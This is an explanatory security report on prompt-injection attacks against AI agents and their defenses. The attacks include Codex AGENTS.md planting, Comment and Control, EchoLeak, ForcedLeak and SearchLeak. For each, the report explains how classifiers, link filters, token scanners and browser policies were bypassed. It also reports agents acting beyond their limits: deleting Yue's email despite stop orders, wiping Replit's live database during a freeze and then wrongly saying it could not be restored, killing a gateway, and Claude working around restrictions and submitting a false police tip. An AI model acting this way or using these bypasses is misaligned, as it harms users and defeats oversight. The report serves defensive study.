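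But both runs used the same working folder. Codex loads a file called AGENTS.md from that folder at the start of every run and follows its instructions. Meged showed that text in an issue could lead the first run to write this file. The program between the two runs checked the classification, which was valid, and the second run, which had a token, then loaded the attacker's instructions. The first run had no tools, according to the notes on the talk, but it could write a file, so the restriction evidently didn't remove that ability.

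The mechanism resembles MemoryTrap's, except that the planted text only has to last until the next step of the same job. The workflow treated the classification as the first run's only output. The second run then accepted AGENTS.md as the project's own instructions, with no record of who had last changed it.

It is debatable whether this is a flaw in Codex or in one workflow. The first run apparently wrote only where its sandbox allowed, so in a narrow sense the sandbox worked. On that view, the mistake was reusing the folder, and workflow builders have to avoid it. Part of OpenAI's response fits this view. The company hardened its own repository and, according to Underhill, documented AGENTS.md as untrusted input, which leaves other operators to act on the documentation.

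Meged's answer draws on Codex's sandbox notes. The sandbox already protected Git hooks, small programs that Git runs automatically, because someone who can write a hook can have it run later with the user's authority. Someone who can edit AGENTS.md gets the same kind of delayed control, through a model instead of a program. This is the stronger argument, since OpenAI had already accepted that some files inside a permitted folder need protection. *Elad Meged (Novee Security)* also reports that OpenAI added AGENTS.md to the protected files, which goes further than a warning in the documentation.

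OpenAI also split the workflow into two jobs with separate copies of the project, stopped passing the folder between them and made the sandbox read-only. A planted instruction file therefore can't reach the run with the token, even if no one recognizes the file as malicious. OpenAI made these changes only in its own repository, and the researchers warned that other organizations whose agents make several passes over one folder may still be exposed. Underhill's comparison of the three vendors gives no severity score or CVE for Codex, so a security team that relies on CVE alerts could easily miss the problem.

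### Comment and Control

Four months before the Black Hat talk, the security engineer Aonan Guan published a related attack called Comment and Control, developed with Zhengyu Liu and Gavin Zhong of Johns Hopkins University. It worked on Anthropic's Claude Code Security Review, Google's Gemini CLI Action and GitHub's Copilot Agent. The name refers to the attack's route, because the malicious text arrives in a GitHub comment, issue or title and the stolen credentials also leave through GitHub. The table combines Guan's post, which ThreatCluster republished as *Comment And Control Prompt Injection Credential Theft Claude Code Gemini Cli* (2026), with later details from SecurityWeek's *Claude Code, Gemini CLI, GitHub Copilot Agents Vulnerable to Prompt Injection*.

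| Agent | Vendor's assessment | Reward | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code Security Review | Critical, 9.4 | $100 | Blocked one command and updated the documentation |
| Gemini CLI Action | Accepted the report | $1,337 | Added protective instructions to the system prompt |
| Copilot Agent | Known limitation of the architecture | $500 | Exploring further restrictions |

The Claude attack worked mostly because a layer of defense was missing. The security reviewer inserted the title of a proposed code change directly into its prompt and ran with no limits on its tools. Anthropic said the component "is not designed to be hardened against prompt injection". Guan objects that the fix, which blocked a single command, leaves the agent with far more access than a reviewer needs. Guan believes the attack would still work with a different command, but didn't attempt a full bypass after the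 fix.

Google's first response left the agent's tools unchanged and relied on the model to follow the added instructions. Nine days after Guan's post, Google published the advisory on allowlist enforcement. This addresses part of Guan's criticism if the operator writes a strict allowlist.

Copilot is the most useful case for judging layered defense, because GitHub had added three runtime controls to stop credential theft. An environment filter removed secrets from the process that runs the agent's commands, but left them in other processes on the same machine, which the agent could inspect, as in Gemini CLI. A scanner searched the agent's outgoing changes for the prefixes of GitHub tokens, so it missed encoded tokens. A firewall restricted outgoing traffic to approved sites, but these included GitHub, where Copilot sends its code, so it didn't block credentials sent there.

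A person also has to assign the issue to Copilot, but the malicious instructions were in a part of the issue that GitHub doesn't display. The user therefore approved a request that looked harmless, and the agent read the hidden instructions along with it. GitHub at first closed the report as a known issue that it couldn't reproduce, then reopened it after Guan used the product's own code to show that the filter was supposed to prevent the attack.

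These controls examine different things and work in different ways, as AgentWard recommends. Each had a chance to stop the same theft, but they failed for three separate reasons, and Guan, who had studied the product's code, could prepare for each one. An attacker who knows of a hole in every layer can build one attack that uses them all, even if the layers rarely fail together on ordinary traffic.

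Guan proposes giving an agent only the tools, secrets and network access that its task requires. This can't remove the conflict completely, since an agent that labels issues needs some way to change labels. OpenAI's repaired workflow comes closer to doing so than the other fixes, because it keeps the token away from the run that reads the stranger's text.

### Evidence of real attacks

No public evidence shows that anyone other than researchers has exploited the two numbered vulnerabilities. The US cybersecurity agency CISA recorded no exploitation of either when it assessed them in late June. OpenCVE's *CVE-2026-12537* (2026) shows that the Gemini CLI flaw isn't in CISA's catalog of exploited vulnerabilities. As of November 15, OffSeq's *CVE-2026-12537* (2026) also listed the flaw as not known to be exploited and gave it a 0.2% chance of being exploited within 30 days. The severity score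 of 10.0 is consistent with that low probability because it measures how bad an attack could be.

This is weaker evidence of safety than it may appear. Stolen credentials can pass through job logs, and Guan points out that ordinary users seldom check these logs. A few extra downloads on Hugging Face would also attract little attention.

Attackers have already exploited this kind of workflow to attack another product. In February 2026, according to Tenki, someone put malicious instructions in the title of an issue for Cline, a coding agent whose project used Claude to sort issues. The attackers stole a publishing token and released an unauthorized version of Cline, which installed another AI agent that was not itself malicious. The release was removed within eight hours.

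*Clinejection*, written by the researcher who discovered the weakness, explains how an attacker could get from Cline's issue-sorting workflow to its software releases. The attacker could use that workflow to poison GitHub's build cache, which stores files so that later workflows can run faster, and then steal credentials from the workflows that published nightly test versions. Those credentials had the same power as the ones for official releases. As in Codex, a low-privilege step could alter files that a more privileged step later trusted. The researcher had tried several times to warn Cline, which fixed the problem only after the details became public.

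Attempts have continued. In November 2026, rulestack's *83 hidden commands in GitHub issues and PRs targeted CI* reported that the security firm Radware had found 83 issues, proposed code changes and comments containing hidden commands that targeted automated workflows in 61 repositories. The count covers all attempts, whether or not they led to theft.

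## EchoLeak, an email that passed four defenses

Unlike the GitHub attacks, which stole credentials from automated workflows, EchoLeak targeted an office worker's email and files. It extracted the data through an answer that the assistant displayed on screen. Aim Labs, the research arm of the security firm Aim Security, found the flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, reported it to Microsoft in January 2025 and published it in June as CVE-2025-32711.

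Copilot answers an employee's questions by retrieving relevant material from their mailbox, files, shared sites and chats and adding it to the model's context. Outsiders can't query Copilot, but they can send an employee an email, and Copilot may retrieve that email alongside internal documents. In Aim Labs' demonstration, an outsider's email contained instructions for Copilot. When the employee later asked about a work topic, Copilot retrieved the email and followed the instructions. Its answer included an image whose web address contained the most sensitive item in its context. When the browser tried to load the image, it sent that address, including the sensitive item, to the attacker's server. The employee had to ask Copilot a question but didn't have to click anything, so Aim Labs calls the attack "zero-click".

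Nearly all public information about the defenses comes from Aim Labs, which published its account in Ravia (2025), *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*. A later case study, *EchoLeak* by Reddy and Gujral (2025), analyzes the published material without reproducing the attack. Both list a classifier that screens incoming text, a filter that removes links from answers, and a browser policy that limits where content may load from. Ravia adds a fourth defense, the references Copilot gives to its sources. Neither lists an existing barrier between outside content and the user's own data, though Reddy and Gujral propose one as a remedy.

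### The classifier on incoming text

Microsoft built the classifier to stop prompt injections before they reached the model. It checked incoming text for signs of instructions to the assistant. Aim Labs got past it by addressing its instructions to the employee and never mentioning AI.

This was close to an ordinary miss, because the injection was in the text the classifier examined. Ravia considers such an email difficult but not impossible to detect, and adds that developers have few good collections of real injections for training a classifier. But the danger also depended on what Copilot could access. A request to gather project details is routine when a person reads it and decides whether to comply, but dangerous when an assistant with access to the whole mailbox acts on it. A classifier reading one email has no information about what Copilot will later retrieve alongside it.

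### Outside email and internal files in one context

Copilot placed the outsider's email in the same context as the employee's internal documents. Copilot can read only what the employee is allowed to read, a limit Microsoft describes as a way to contain the damage from an injection. The limit worked as designed in EchoLeak, since the employee had a right to see every item that Copilot could leak. But it doesn't check whose instructions Copilot is following when it reads a document. Ravia calls the result an "LLM scope violation" and compares the email to an unprivileged program that gets a privileged one to open files for it.

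Reddy and Gujral suggest that Copilot either label outside text so that the model gives it no authority, or answer from internal sources alone unless the user asks for external ones. Labels work only if the model follows them, while the second option keeps the email out of the context. Microsoft researchers had already published a labeling method, Spotlighting, in 2024, but neither account of EchoLeak lists it among the defenses that Aim Labs faced.

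### The link filter and the browser policy

After the model wrote an answer, Copilot removed links to outside sites so that the employee could not click one with private data in its address. The filter searched for the usual way of writing a link in Markdown, the text format used for the answers. Markdown allows other ways of writing links and images, which the display software recognized and the filter did not, much like the mismatched command lists in Claude Code. The researchers first had only a link that the employee would have to click, then switched to an image, which browsers load automatically.

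The browser policy then stopped them. A content security policy is a website's list of the domains from which the browser may load content. The attacker's server wasn't on Copilot's list, so the browser blocked requests to it. But the list included many Microsoft services, some of which fetch other web addresses on request. The first one Aim Labs found, in SharePoint, worked only if the employee accepted an invitation to the attacker's site. A Teams service had no such condition. The browser contacted that service, as the policy allowed, and the service contacted the attacker's server.

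The policy worked as designed, but it governs only the browser's own requests, and the second request came from a Microsoft server. This is a gap between layers in the strict sense, whereas the link filter had a bug. CVE-2026-54316, a flaw in Claude Code's list of approved websites, also came from treating an approved domain as a safe destination.

### The source references

Copilot normally cites the sources for its answers, which might have shown the employee that a stranger's email had influenced this one. The email contained an instruction not to mention it, and Copilot complied. This defense relied on the same model that the attacker was already directing. Even a working citation could only have helped someone notice the theft, because the data left as soon as the answer appeared. The other three defenses on Ravia's list could have stopped the leak.

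### Did the defenses share an assumption?

The immediate causes were an email's wording, an unusual way of writing links, a relay service and a model that followed the email's instructions. They had little in common, and no single patch would have fixed them all.

The classifier checked whom the email seemed to address, the link filter checked how a link was written, and the browser policy checked a request's domain. None of the three had a record that an outsider had written the instructions, or that the outgoing address contained internal data. Copilot could have recorded both facts when it retrieved the material. With that record, even a crude output rule, such as refusing to load any outside image after the model has read an outsider's email, would have blocked the leak. The formula for correlated errors doesn't account for this shared omission, because the three controls checked different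 inputs.

Willison, a software developer who discussed Ravia's article in a post with the same title, attributes such leaks to the combination of access to private data, exposure to text from untrusted sources and a way to send data out. An assistant that reads email and displays web content has all three because users want each of them. Willison had already seen similar attacks on a dozen products.

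Closing any one of these, repairing the link filter, or removing the Teams service from the browser's list would have broken the attack. Such a repair stops only one version of the attack. The layers did make Aim Labs work harder, and the earlier versions needed the victim to click or accept an invitation. But the researchers could study one obstacle at a time until they found a way around it.

Reddy and Gujral include a chart of which remedies should work against each step. They expect labeled text alone to fail against a zero-click leak, and a strict browser policy to succeed. The chart is best read as informed opinion, because its caption calls it theoretical and they state elsewhere that they ran no experiments, although the accompanying text refers to "our tests".

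### Microsoft's fix

According to Reddy and Gujral's timeline, the first repairs came by April 2025 and Microsoft completed the fix in May. Customers had nothing to install because Copilot runs on Microsoft's servers. Microsoft has given few details. Reddy and Gujral say Copilot now strips the unusual links and embedded images from incoming outside content, and that Microsoft reportedly added options to restrict Copilot's use of external communications. The official record, reproduced in GCVE's *CVE-2025-32711*, puts the flaw in a general class of weakness where one component's output reaches another without proper cleaning. That description fits the link filter better than it fits the mixing of outside and internal text.

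There are no known victims. Microsoft told Fortune (2025) that the flaw had not affected customers and that the company was adding more defenses. Microsoft was well placed to check, since the stolen data would have passed through its own Teams service, but it didn't say in its statement what it had examined. As *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) notes, Microsoft scored the flaw's severity at 9.3 out of 10, while the US National Vulnerability Database scored it at 7.5.

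*Trust No AI* (2024) describes a Copilot flaw that was reported in February 2024, before EchoLeak was found in the same product. A phishing email made Copilot search the inbox and hide what it found in a link, which the user had to click. Reddy and Gujral's claim that EchoLeak was the first known use of prompt injection to steal data from a production AI system is therefore too broad. Ravia's narrower claim, that EchoLeak was the first zero-click flaw of its kind in a major AI application, is consistent with the earlier flaw. Microsoft fixed that flaw in July 2024, and six months later Aim Labs had found another route from an email to an outside server.

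### Microsoft's layered approach

A month after the disclosure, in *How Microsoft defends against indirect prompt injection attacks*, Microsoft (2025) set out three groups of defenses.

- **Prevention** makes the model less likely to follow injected text. Besides carefully written system prompts, it includes Spotlighting, which puts markers around outside text, inserts a special character between its words, or encodes the whole text. The system prompt then tells the model to ignore any instructions in the marked material.
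- **Detection** relies on Prompt Shields, a classifier trained on known injection techniques in several languages. Its alerts can also go to a company's security team.
- **Limiting the impact** covers injections that get past the other two. It includes narrower permissions, labels that keep sensitive files away from Copilot, blocks on known ways of sending data out, and the user's consent to risky actions.

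Microsoft assumes that some injections will succeed and wants to design its systems so that these don't harm customers. Where possible, it prefers deterministic defenses, which guarantee that a particular attack fails, to probabilistic ones, which make an attack less likely to work.

EchoLeak shows how narrow a deterministic defense's guarantee can be. The browser policy reliably blocked every domain that wasn't on its list, but it didn't control what an approved service did next. The link filter, too, apparently applied a fixed rule to a fixed set of link formats. Microsoft writes that when someone reports a leak, it looks for variants as well as the specific route. This is the right response, but it requires people to think of the variants before attackers do.

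User consent has a similar limit. Microsoft requires a person to start or approve actions that could send content out, such as sending an email. In EchoLeak, Copilot only displayed an answer, so the employee had no action to approve. Asking for consent before each image loads would block that route, but it would constantly interrupt users.

Information-flow control is the part of Microsoft's program that best addresses the missing record. The system labels data by origin and sensitivity, and enforces rules about what labeled data may influence and where it may go. The 2025 article presents this as research, in a system called FIDES. Microsoft's later guidance for organizations that build AI systems, *Defend against indirect prompt injection attacks*, recommends it as one of ten layers, to keep untrusted content from influencing the model's planning. Microsoft doesn't state there whether Copilot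 works this way. The guidance also lists the drawbacks of so many layers, including slower responses and blocked legitimate actions.

By August 2026, Microsoft's customers had two more options, according to Microsoft 365 for IT Pros' *Microsoft Defender for Office 365 Blocks Prompt Injections* (2026). Defender, Microsoft's email security product, can block messages that contain injections before they reach the mailbox. A separate data-protection rule can prevent Copilot from using any external email, including messages that arrived before an administrator turned the rule on. Microsoft 365 for IT Pros recommends using both.

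The rule is the stronger defense against EchoLeak because it doesn't depend on recognizing an attack. It keeps external emails out of the context, however innocently they are worded. It probably would have prevented EchoLeak, which Ravia believed no setting available to administrators could have done. But with the rule on, a salesperson can't have Copilot summarize a customer's messages. Defender still allows this, but if it judges a message by its text, an email that reads like an ordinary request could get past it, as one got past the original classifier.

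### ForcedLeak and the expired domain

In September 2025, Noma Security disclosed ForcedLeak, an attack on Agentforce, Salesforce's platform for business agents. Companies keep customer records in Salesforce, and many have a web form where potential customers leave their details. Infosecurity Magazine's *Critical Vulnerability in Salesforce AgentForce Exposed* explains that an attacker could put hidden instructions in the form, which Salesforce stored as customer data. When an employee later asked the agent about that data, the agent also followed the hidden instructions.

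In ForcedLeak, a browser policy again allowed only approved domains. One of them had expired, so anyone could buy it cheaply and use it to receive contact details, sales plans and internal messages. EchoLeak required finding a trusted service that would pass the request along, whereas a ForcedLeak attacker only had to buy a trusted domain. Both attacks exploited the assumption that someone trustworthy controlled each domain on the list. ForcedLeak also shows that an approval can stay in place after the reason for it is gone.

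Salesforce took back the domain and began blocking its agents from sending data to web addresses that aren't on a trusted list (The Hacker News, 2025). But ForcedLeak used a listed domain, so the new list will protect customers only as long as somebody keeps checking who owns the domains on it.

### SearchLeak and the return to Copilot

The same assumption reappeared in Microsoft's product a year after EchoLeak. Varonis' *SearchLeak* (2026) describes a flaw in the enterprise search feature of Microsoft 365 Copilot. The attacker's instructions were inside a link to a genuine Microsoft address, which tools that block phishing links were unlikely to flag. If an employee clicked the link, Copilot treated the text in it as a request, searched the mailbox and put what it found into the address of an image.

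Microsoft's output control converted Copilot's answer into plain text so that the browser would not load anything from it. But the control ran only after Copilot had finished writing. The browser displayed the answer as it arrived, so it had already requested the image by then.

The browser policy should still have blocked the attacker's server, so Varonis used Bing, which was on the approved list and fetches images from other sites to search for similar ones. Bing relayed the request, as Teams had in EchoLeak. Microsoft had closed the route through Teams, but Bing, which was also on the list of approved domains that Ravia published in 2025, could still be used.

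Varonis demonstrated the theft of an email's title, which can contain a login code. It says the same method could reach calendars and files, which is plausible because Copilot searches with the employee's full access. Microsoft acknowledged the flaw as CVE-2026-42824 in *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026) and has fixed it. Varonis advises companies to check their approved lists for any service that fetches addresses supplied by users, and to clean an assistant's output as the browser displays it.

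Even a perfect policy on displayed answers would not stop data from leaving by other routes. In ShadowLeak, which researchers reported to OpenAI in June 2025, a hidden instruction in an email made ChatGPT's Deep Research feature search a connected Gmail inbox and visit a web address containing what it found. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* notes that the request came from the research agent on the provider's side, so it might not appear in the user's browser or in the company's monitoring of its own computers. Varonis' *CoSnitch* (2026) describes a similar flaw in the consumer version of Copilot. Varonis reported it to Microsoft in December 2025, and Microsoft patched it the following August. Copilot sent the data out when it fetched a web page to summarize, and on the network that request looked like any other page fetch.

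## Failures with no attacker

In February 2026, an OpenClaw agent began deleting email belonging to Summer Yue, who directs safety and alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab. Nobody had planted anything in the mailbox. The agent was working on a task Yue had set, using access she had granted. She couldn't stop it from her phone.

### The inbox and the missing instruction

In posts that Willison (2026) reproduces, Yue says she asked the agent to check her inbox and suggest what to archive or delete, adding "don't action until I tell you to". The same request had worked well on a small test inbox, but her real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, in which the agent compresses the session. By her account, the agent lost the instruction to wait during that step.

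Gizmodo and Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* reported the incident, but they relied on Yue's posts, so the explanation is her own, and she didn't present it as complete. Before the incident she had deleted every "be proactive" instruction she could find in the agent's files, but she told another user that she might have missed one.

Compaction also doesn't explain why the agent kept going after Yue told it to stop. In a screenshot of the chat, Yue asks at 6:00 PM what the agent is doing, then at 6:01, 6:02 and 6:03 tells it to stop, while it keeps running commands. Those messages were new, so an earlier compaction can't have removed them. Perhaps they waited in a queue until the agent finished its run, or perhaps the model read them and carried on. Either way, "stop" was only more text for the model, and sending it didn't halt the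 program, so Yue had to run to the computer to stop it.

Accounts of the damage differ. Gizmodo reported that the agent deleted the entire inbox. OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026), an AI-generated summary, says hundreds of emails were deleted, and AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* describes only an attempt to delete them. One command in the screenshot moved messages from before February 15 to the trash unless they were on a list to keep.

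The defenses described in earlier sections had little to detect or block here. The inbox contained no injection for an input filter to catch, and the agent evidently had permission to delete emails. Compaction belongs to the memory stage, but most memory defenses look for entries that shouldn't be there, such as planted memories, whereas the problem here was missing information.

According to 3DTested, the agent afterwards edited MEMORY.md, a file whose contents survive compaction. A rule saved there would still have been in context when the deletions began. But the site also suggests that the agent had kept a vague version of the order and carried on anyway. If so, preserving the exact words might not have been enough.

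### Replit and the code freeze

Seven months earlier, Replit's coding agent deleted live data belonging to a customer, Jason Lemkin, even though he had told it to change nothing. Replit lets people build and host software by describing what they want. Lemkin, who founded the software-business community SaaStr, was using it to build an application and posting about the project on X.

By Lemkin's account, he had declared a code freeze, a period in which nobody changes the software, and had told the agent to do nothing further without permission. The agent then ran a command that wiped the production database, which served the live application and held records on about 1,200 executives and nearly as many companies. The agent told Lemkin that the data couldn't be restored, but he restored it with a rollback.

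Lemkin also posted the agent's explanation, which was that it had panicked on seeing empty query results. This is poor evidence of the cause, because a language model can produce a plausible account of its behavior without access to what caused it. The agent's permissions are easier to establish, because Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed that an agent doing development work had deleted production data and said this should never have been possible. The freeze was an instruction to the model, and the execution stage still accepted destructive commands on the live database.

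Masad announced that Replit was automatically separating development databases from production ones, so the same command run during development would empty only a test copy. The agent could still rewrite the code during the freeze, however. Another change, a mode for planning and chat only, comes closer to enforcing a freeze because the agent can't edit the project in that mode. Masad also pointed to Replit's existing one-click restore and said that the agent, which had lacked the company's internal documentation, would have to search it.

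Nothing in Lemkin's account suggests that compaction removed the freeze instruction. So a longer context window, which might have helped Yue, can't be relied on to prevent a failure like this one.

### From a suspicious address to an outage

*Taming OpenClaw*, the paper whose table shows most threats covered by a single layer, includes a case in which no instruction was lost or disobeyed. In the main text, Deng and colleagues describe a basic diagnostic request that escalated into an outage, but the full prompt, in an appendix, asked for more than a diagnosis. The user reported a suspicious crawler, a program that visits websites automatically, and asked the agent to "completely eliminate" the risk as soon as possible and to do so without asking for confirmation.

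The agent listed the network connections and flagged one address, as well as repeated remote-login connections from another. It also noticed that OpenClaw's gateway, the program through which users reach the agent, was exposed to the network with authentication switched off. It tried to block the addresses, but the firewall tool wasn't installed. It then tried to fix the gateway's settings, but a limit on which folders it could write to blocked the change. Next it tried to restart the gateway through the system's service manager, which couldn't find it. Finally, the agent killed the gateway process and tried to start it again by hand. The gateway didn't recover, the web interface became inaccessible, and the agent's reply was cut off partway.

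Deng and colleagues conclude that the agent exceeded its authority by moving from analysis to changing a production system. That is debatable, because the user had asked for the risk to be removed and had waived confirmation. A stronger criticism is that the restart no longer served a purpose, because the folder limit had blocked the settings change that would have justified it. The limit protected the settings file as designed, but didn't stop the agent from shutting down the program that used the file.

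### Why checks on single actions miss drift

A rule layer checks a proposed command against dangerous patterns, and a permission check determines whether the agent may use a tool. Neither measures how far the agent has strayed from its task. The same command to restart a service can be routine maintenance in one session and cause an outage in another.

An LLM judge can take more of the session into account, but it may compare each step with the wrong thing. Let g₀ be the task the user set and g₁, g₂, … gₙ the aims that the agent's successive actions serve. Suppose that a reviewer could measure the distance d between two aims, and approved any step whose aim was within ε of the previous one. The approvals would then guarantee only that

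d(g₀, gₙ) ≤ nε.

With ε = 0.05, an agent could be 0.05 from its task after one step and 1.0 away after twenty without failing a check. Comparing every step with g₀ would keep the distance at or below 0.05, but the reviewer would have to keep a copy of the original request outside the context that the agent compresses.

Deng and colleagues propose a similar design, which keeps a frozen representation of the original system prompt, periodically measures how far the working context has moved from the original objective, and raises an alert or refreshes the context when the gap grows too large. They haven't tested it on these cases. Yue gave her instruction in a chat message, so a frozen system prompt would probably not have contained it. Distance in meaning is also a poor measure of whether an action is authorized. "Suggest which emails to delete" and "delete these emails" are close in meaning,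 but the user had permitted only the first.

Ying and colleagues want a reviewer to evaluate the whole sequence of planned actions, which should help when harm comes from a combination of steps. They describe the instruction lost in the inbox incident as a ban on deleting any emails, but Yue's actual instruction was conditional, which makes it harder to enforce. Removing the agent's permission to delete would enforce a ban, while a conditional rule needs a control that checks whether the user has approved and which emails the approval covers.

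A reviewer who could see Yue's original message could have objected to the first deletion. In the outage case, a reviewer who could see the original prompt would have seen that the user wanted no questions. Deng and colleagues still think firewall changes and restarts should have required explicit confirmation. That is probably right for a production server, but it means the system sometimes has to override the user's instructions.

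### Actions that Anthropic found months later

Yue and Lemkin noticed the damage quickly because they were watching. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 9, 2026) covers cases that could take much longer to detect. The company found that Claude had run commands on a server, submitted sensitive forms on real websites, reached data restricted by a token or a fee, and got around limits on a tool for fetching web pages. Some of the sites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic judged the real-world impact of the cases found so far to be minimal.

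On July 18, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a form to a Philadelphia police website indicating that it might have information about an unsolved murder. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved* (2026), an Associated Press story, explains that the model's task was to invent example tasks for randomly selected web pages and carry them out. Filling in a form is an ordinary way to complete such a task, so a check on that action alone would have had to identify the form's purpose to catch the problem.

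The police learned of the tip only when Anthropic told them on October 7 (CBS News, *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"*, 2026), 81 days after it was submitted. *Anthropic AI Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (Mitchell, 2026) cites a TechCrunch report that Anthropic itself took more than two months to discover it. The tip had been marked as spam in the website's records and nobody had forwarded it to the police, so a control on the recipient's side limited the harm.

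An earlier investigation shows why such searches take so long. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude gained unauthorized access to outside systems during security tests. Claude's instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the open internet. Anthropic found three of the cases by searching about 141,000 transcripts. That search missed a group of transcripts, and the fourth case, from January 2026, was discovered only after Anthropic identified the group in August. Anthropic then scanned roughly 481 million transcripts, and a first pass flagged 9.2 million (1.9%) for Claude to review. The scan found no further cases of similar or greater severity.

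Reviewing transcripts can reveal patterns that checks on single actions would miss, but it comes too late to prevent those actions. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that Anthropic cut live web access for its internal evaluations after the October findings. A Korean-language summary, *Anthropic이 공개한, Claude 모델 평가 중 발생한 4가지 의도치 않은 행동들에 대한* (2026), says the suspension will last until the company has confirmed its security and monitoring measures. It also says Anthropic thinks clearer statements of the target, the permitted actions and the network boundary might have avoided some of the failures. Because real users give ambiguous tasks every day, the company also relies on training and classifiers.

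### Rules stated in context and rules enforced at execution

The calendar user's request not to move existing appointments is a stated rule, which works only if it stays in the model's context and the model follows it. Software can instead enforce a rule by checking it whenever the agent tries to act, regardless of what is in the model's context.

| Case | What the agent had been told | What execution permitted | What ended or limited the harm |
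|---|---|---|---|
| Yue's inbox | Wait for approval | Deleting email | Yue reached the computer |
| Replit | Change nothing during the freeze | Destructive commands on live data | A rollback |
| OpenClaw outage | Remove the risk without confirmation | Killing the gateway process | Nothing prevented the outage |
| Anthropic's security tests | There is no internet access | Connections to the open internet | Anthropic's later searches found the cases |

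In the security tests, stating the limit may have been worse than stating none, because a model that believed the statement would have reason to treat a real company's system as part of the simulation.

Splitting the task in two could have enforced Yue's rule. The agent would have read-only access to the mailbox and produce a list of suggested deletions. After Yue approved the list, an ordinary program would delete exactly those messages. Compaction could still make the suggestions worse, but it couldn't cause a deletion that Yue hadn't approved.

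Somebody has to build this separately for email, calendars, files and every other service, and the user has to do more of the work. Approving 3,000 messages one at a time, at five seconds each, would take more than four hours. Approving them as a single batch takes a moment, but then the user may not read the list. Replit's separation of databases also adds a step, because a finished change has to be moved to the live system. Anthropic's suspension, the bluntest of these measures, prevents more accidents on live websites during internal evaluations, but without live access Anthropic also learns less about how Claude behaves there.

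Enforcing one rule can also lead the agent to an action that no rule covers. Anthropic attributes most of the behavior in its October report to what it calls persistence, in which Claude "works around a restriction instead of stopping". The OpenClaw agent similarly responded to each failed attempt by trying a more drastic step. An error message that only refuses one action leaves the agent free to look for an alternative.

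Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a control that avoids this, a classifier that checks for attempts to probe or escape a test environment and for unexpected internet access. When it flags one, it blocks the action before the tool call runs, ends the task and alerts a person. Ending the task prevents the agent from trying another route, but every false alarm ends a task unnecessarily and takes up someone's time. The classifier can also miss an attempt, so it is less reliable than not giving the agent the permission at all.

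These drawbacks make it impractical to enforce every user instruction. The best candidates for enforcement are actions that are hard to reverse or that affect other people, such as wiping a live database or submitting a form to the police. For most other actions, a reliable way to undo them may be more practical than a rule, as Lemkin's rollback suggests, provided the agent can't also delete the backups.

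## Do rule-based and model-based checks on agent actions miss the same cases?

Many agents check each proposed action with both a rule layer and an LLM judge before running it. The research agenda *Reliable Agentic Data Systems* (2026) describes as "a key unanswered question" whether an agent's protection layers fail independently enough for such a combination to provide real assurance. In October 2026, Yang offered a partial answer by running one rule layer and four LLM judges on the same 1,119 actions.

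### The actions, the rules and the judges

Each action is a proposed tool call, written as a test case and labeled "allow", "warn" or "block". Yang measured misses on the 560 actions labeled "block" and false alarms on the 379 labeled "allow". The 180 actions labeled "warn" count toward neither. The actions come from three collections:

| Collection | Actions | Dangerous actions | Relation to the rules | Share the rules missed |
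|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal | 300 | 129 | The developers tuned the rules on it | 6.2% |
| Independent | 630 | 344 | Written after an early version of the rules, which the developers then patched | 6.1% |
| External | 189 | 87 | Covers cloud accounts, databases and other areas the rules weren't written for | 52.9% |

The rule layer consists of 174 text patterns and uses no model. It belongs to AgentTrust, a program Yang also developed, which intercepts agents' actions. The judges were GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Haiku, Sonnet and Opus. They received the text of each action but not its human-written description, because 126 of the descriptions of dangerous actions contained a word that revealed the answer. Nobody adjusted the actions to get past the layers, so the study doesn't cover adaptive attacks.

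A layer could allow an action, warn about it, block it or escalate it to a human. An escalated action hasn't run but still might, so Yang scores every result twice. Lenient scoring counts an escalation as a catch, and strict scoring counts it as a miss. A warning is a miss under both, because the action still goes ahead.

### Multiplication-equivalent layers

Under lenient scoring, the rules missed 13.4% of the dangerous actions, while Opus and Haiku each missed 10.5%. If the rules and Opus erred independently, their misses would overlap on 1.4% of the actions (0.134 × 0.105). They overlapped on 7 of the 560 actions, or 1.3%. Opus and Haiku's misses overlapped on 29 actions, or 5.2%, compared with the 1.1% expected if they erred independently.

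Yang converts such results into a number of multiplication-equivalent layers, meaning the number of independent layers that would give the same joint miss rate. Let g be the geometric mean of the layers' miss rates, which for two layers is √(p₁p₂). If n independent layers each missed a share g, they would jointly miss gⁿ. Setting this equal to the observed joint miss rate and solving for n gives

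n = ln(joint miss rate) / ln(g).

For Opus and Haiku, g is 0.105, so n = −2.96 / −2.25, or about 1.32, with a 95% interval of 1.16 to 1.49. The second judge added roughly a third of the protection that an independent layer of the same quality would have added. For the rules and Opus, g is √(0.134 × 0.105) = 0.119, so n = −4.38 / −2.13, or about 2.06. A value above 2 means that the two layers missed the same actions less often than chance would predict, but this small excess is not meaningful because there were only seven joint misses and the 95% interval runs from 1.72 to 2.48.

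The lowest possible value of n, its floor, isn't always 1. Two layers overlap completely when the weaker one misses everything that the stronger one misses. The joint miss rate then equals the stronger layer's own miss rate, and

floor = ln(smallest miss rate) / ln(g).

The floor is 1.00 for Opus and Haiku, which have equal miss rates, and 1.06 for the rules and Opus. The floor rises quickly as the miss rates move apart. Yang also tested a crude blocklist of 50 patterns that missed 85.7% of the dangerous actions. Paired with a judge, it scored between 1.91 and 1.97. These scores are close to the value for independence, but they are also only slightly above the floors for these pairs, which are 1.83 to 1.88.

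The measure also doesn't account for how well each layer works. If two layers each missed half of all dangerous actions and their errors were independent, they would score a perfect 2, but a quarter of the dangerous actions would still get through.

### Rules add more than another judge

The table gives the range across all six pairs of judges and all four pairs of the rules with a judge.

| Pair | Escalations count as | Equivalent layers | Floor | Median correlation | Pairs with a significant correlation |
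|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two judges | Caught | 1.21–1.57 | 1.00–1.41 | 0.34 | 6 of 6 |
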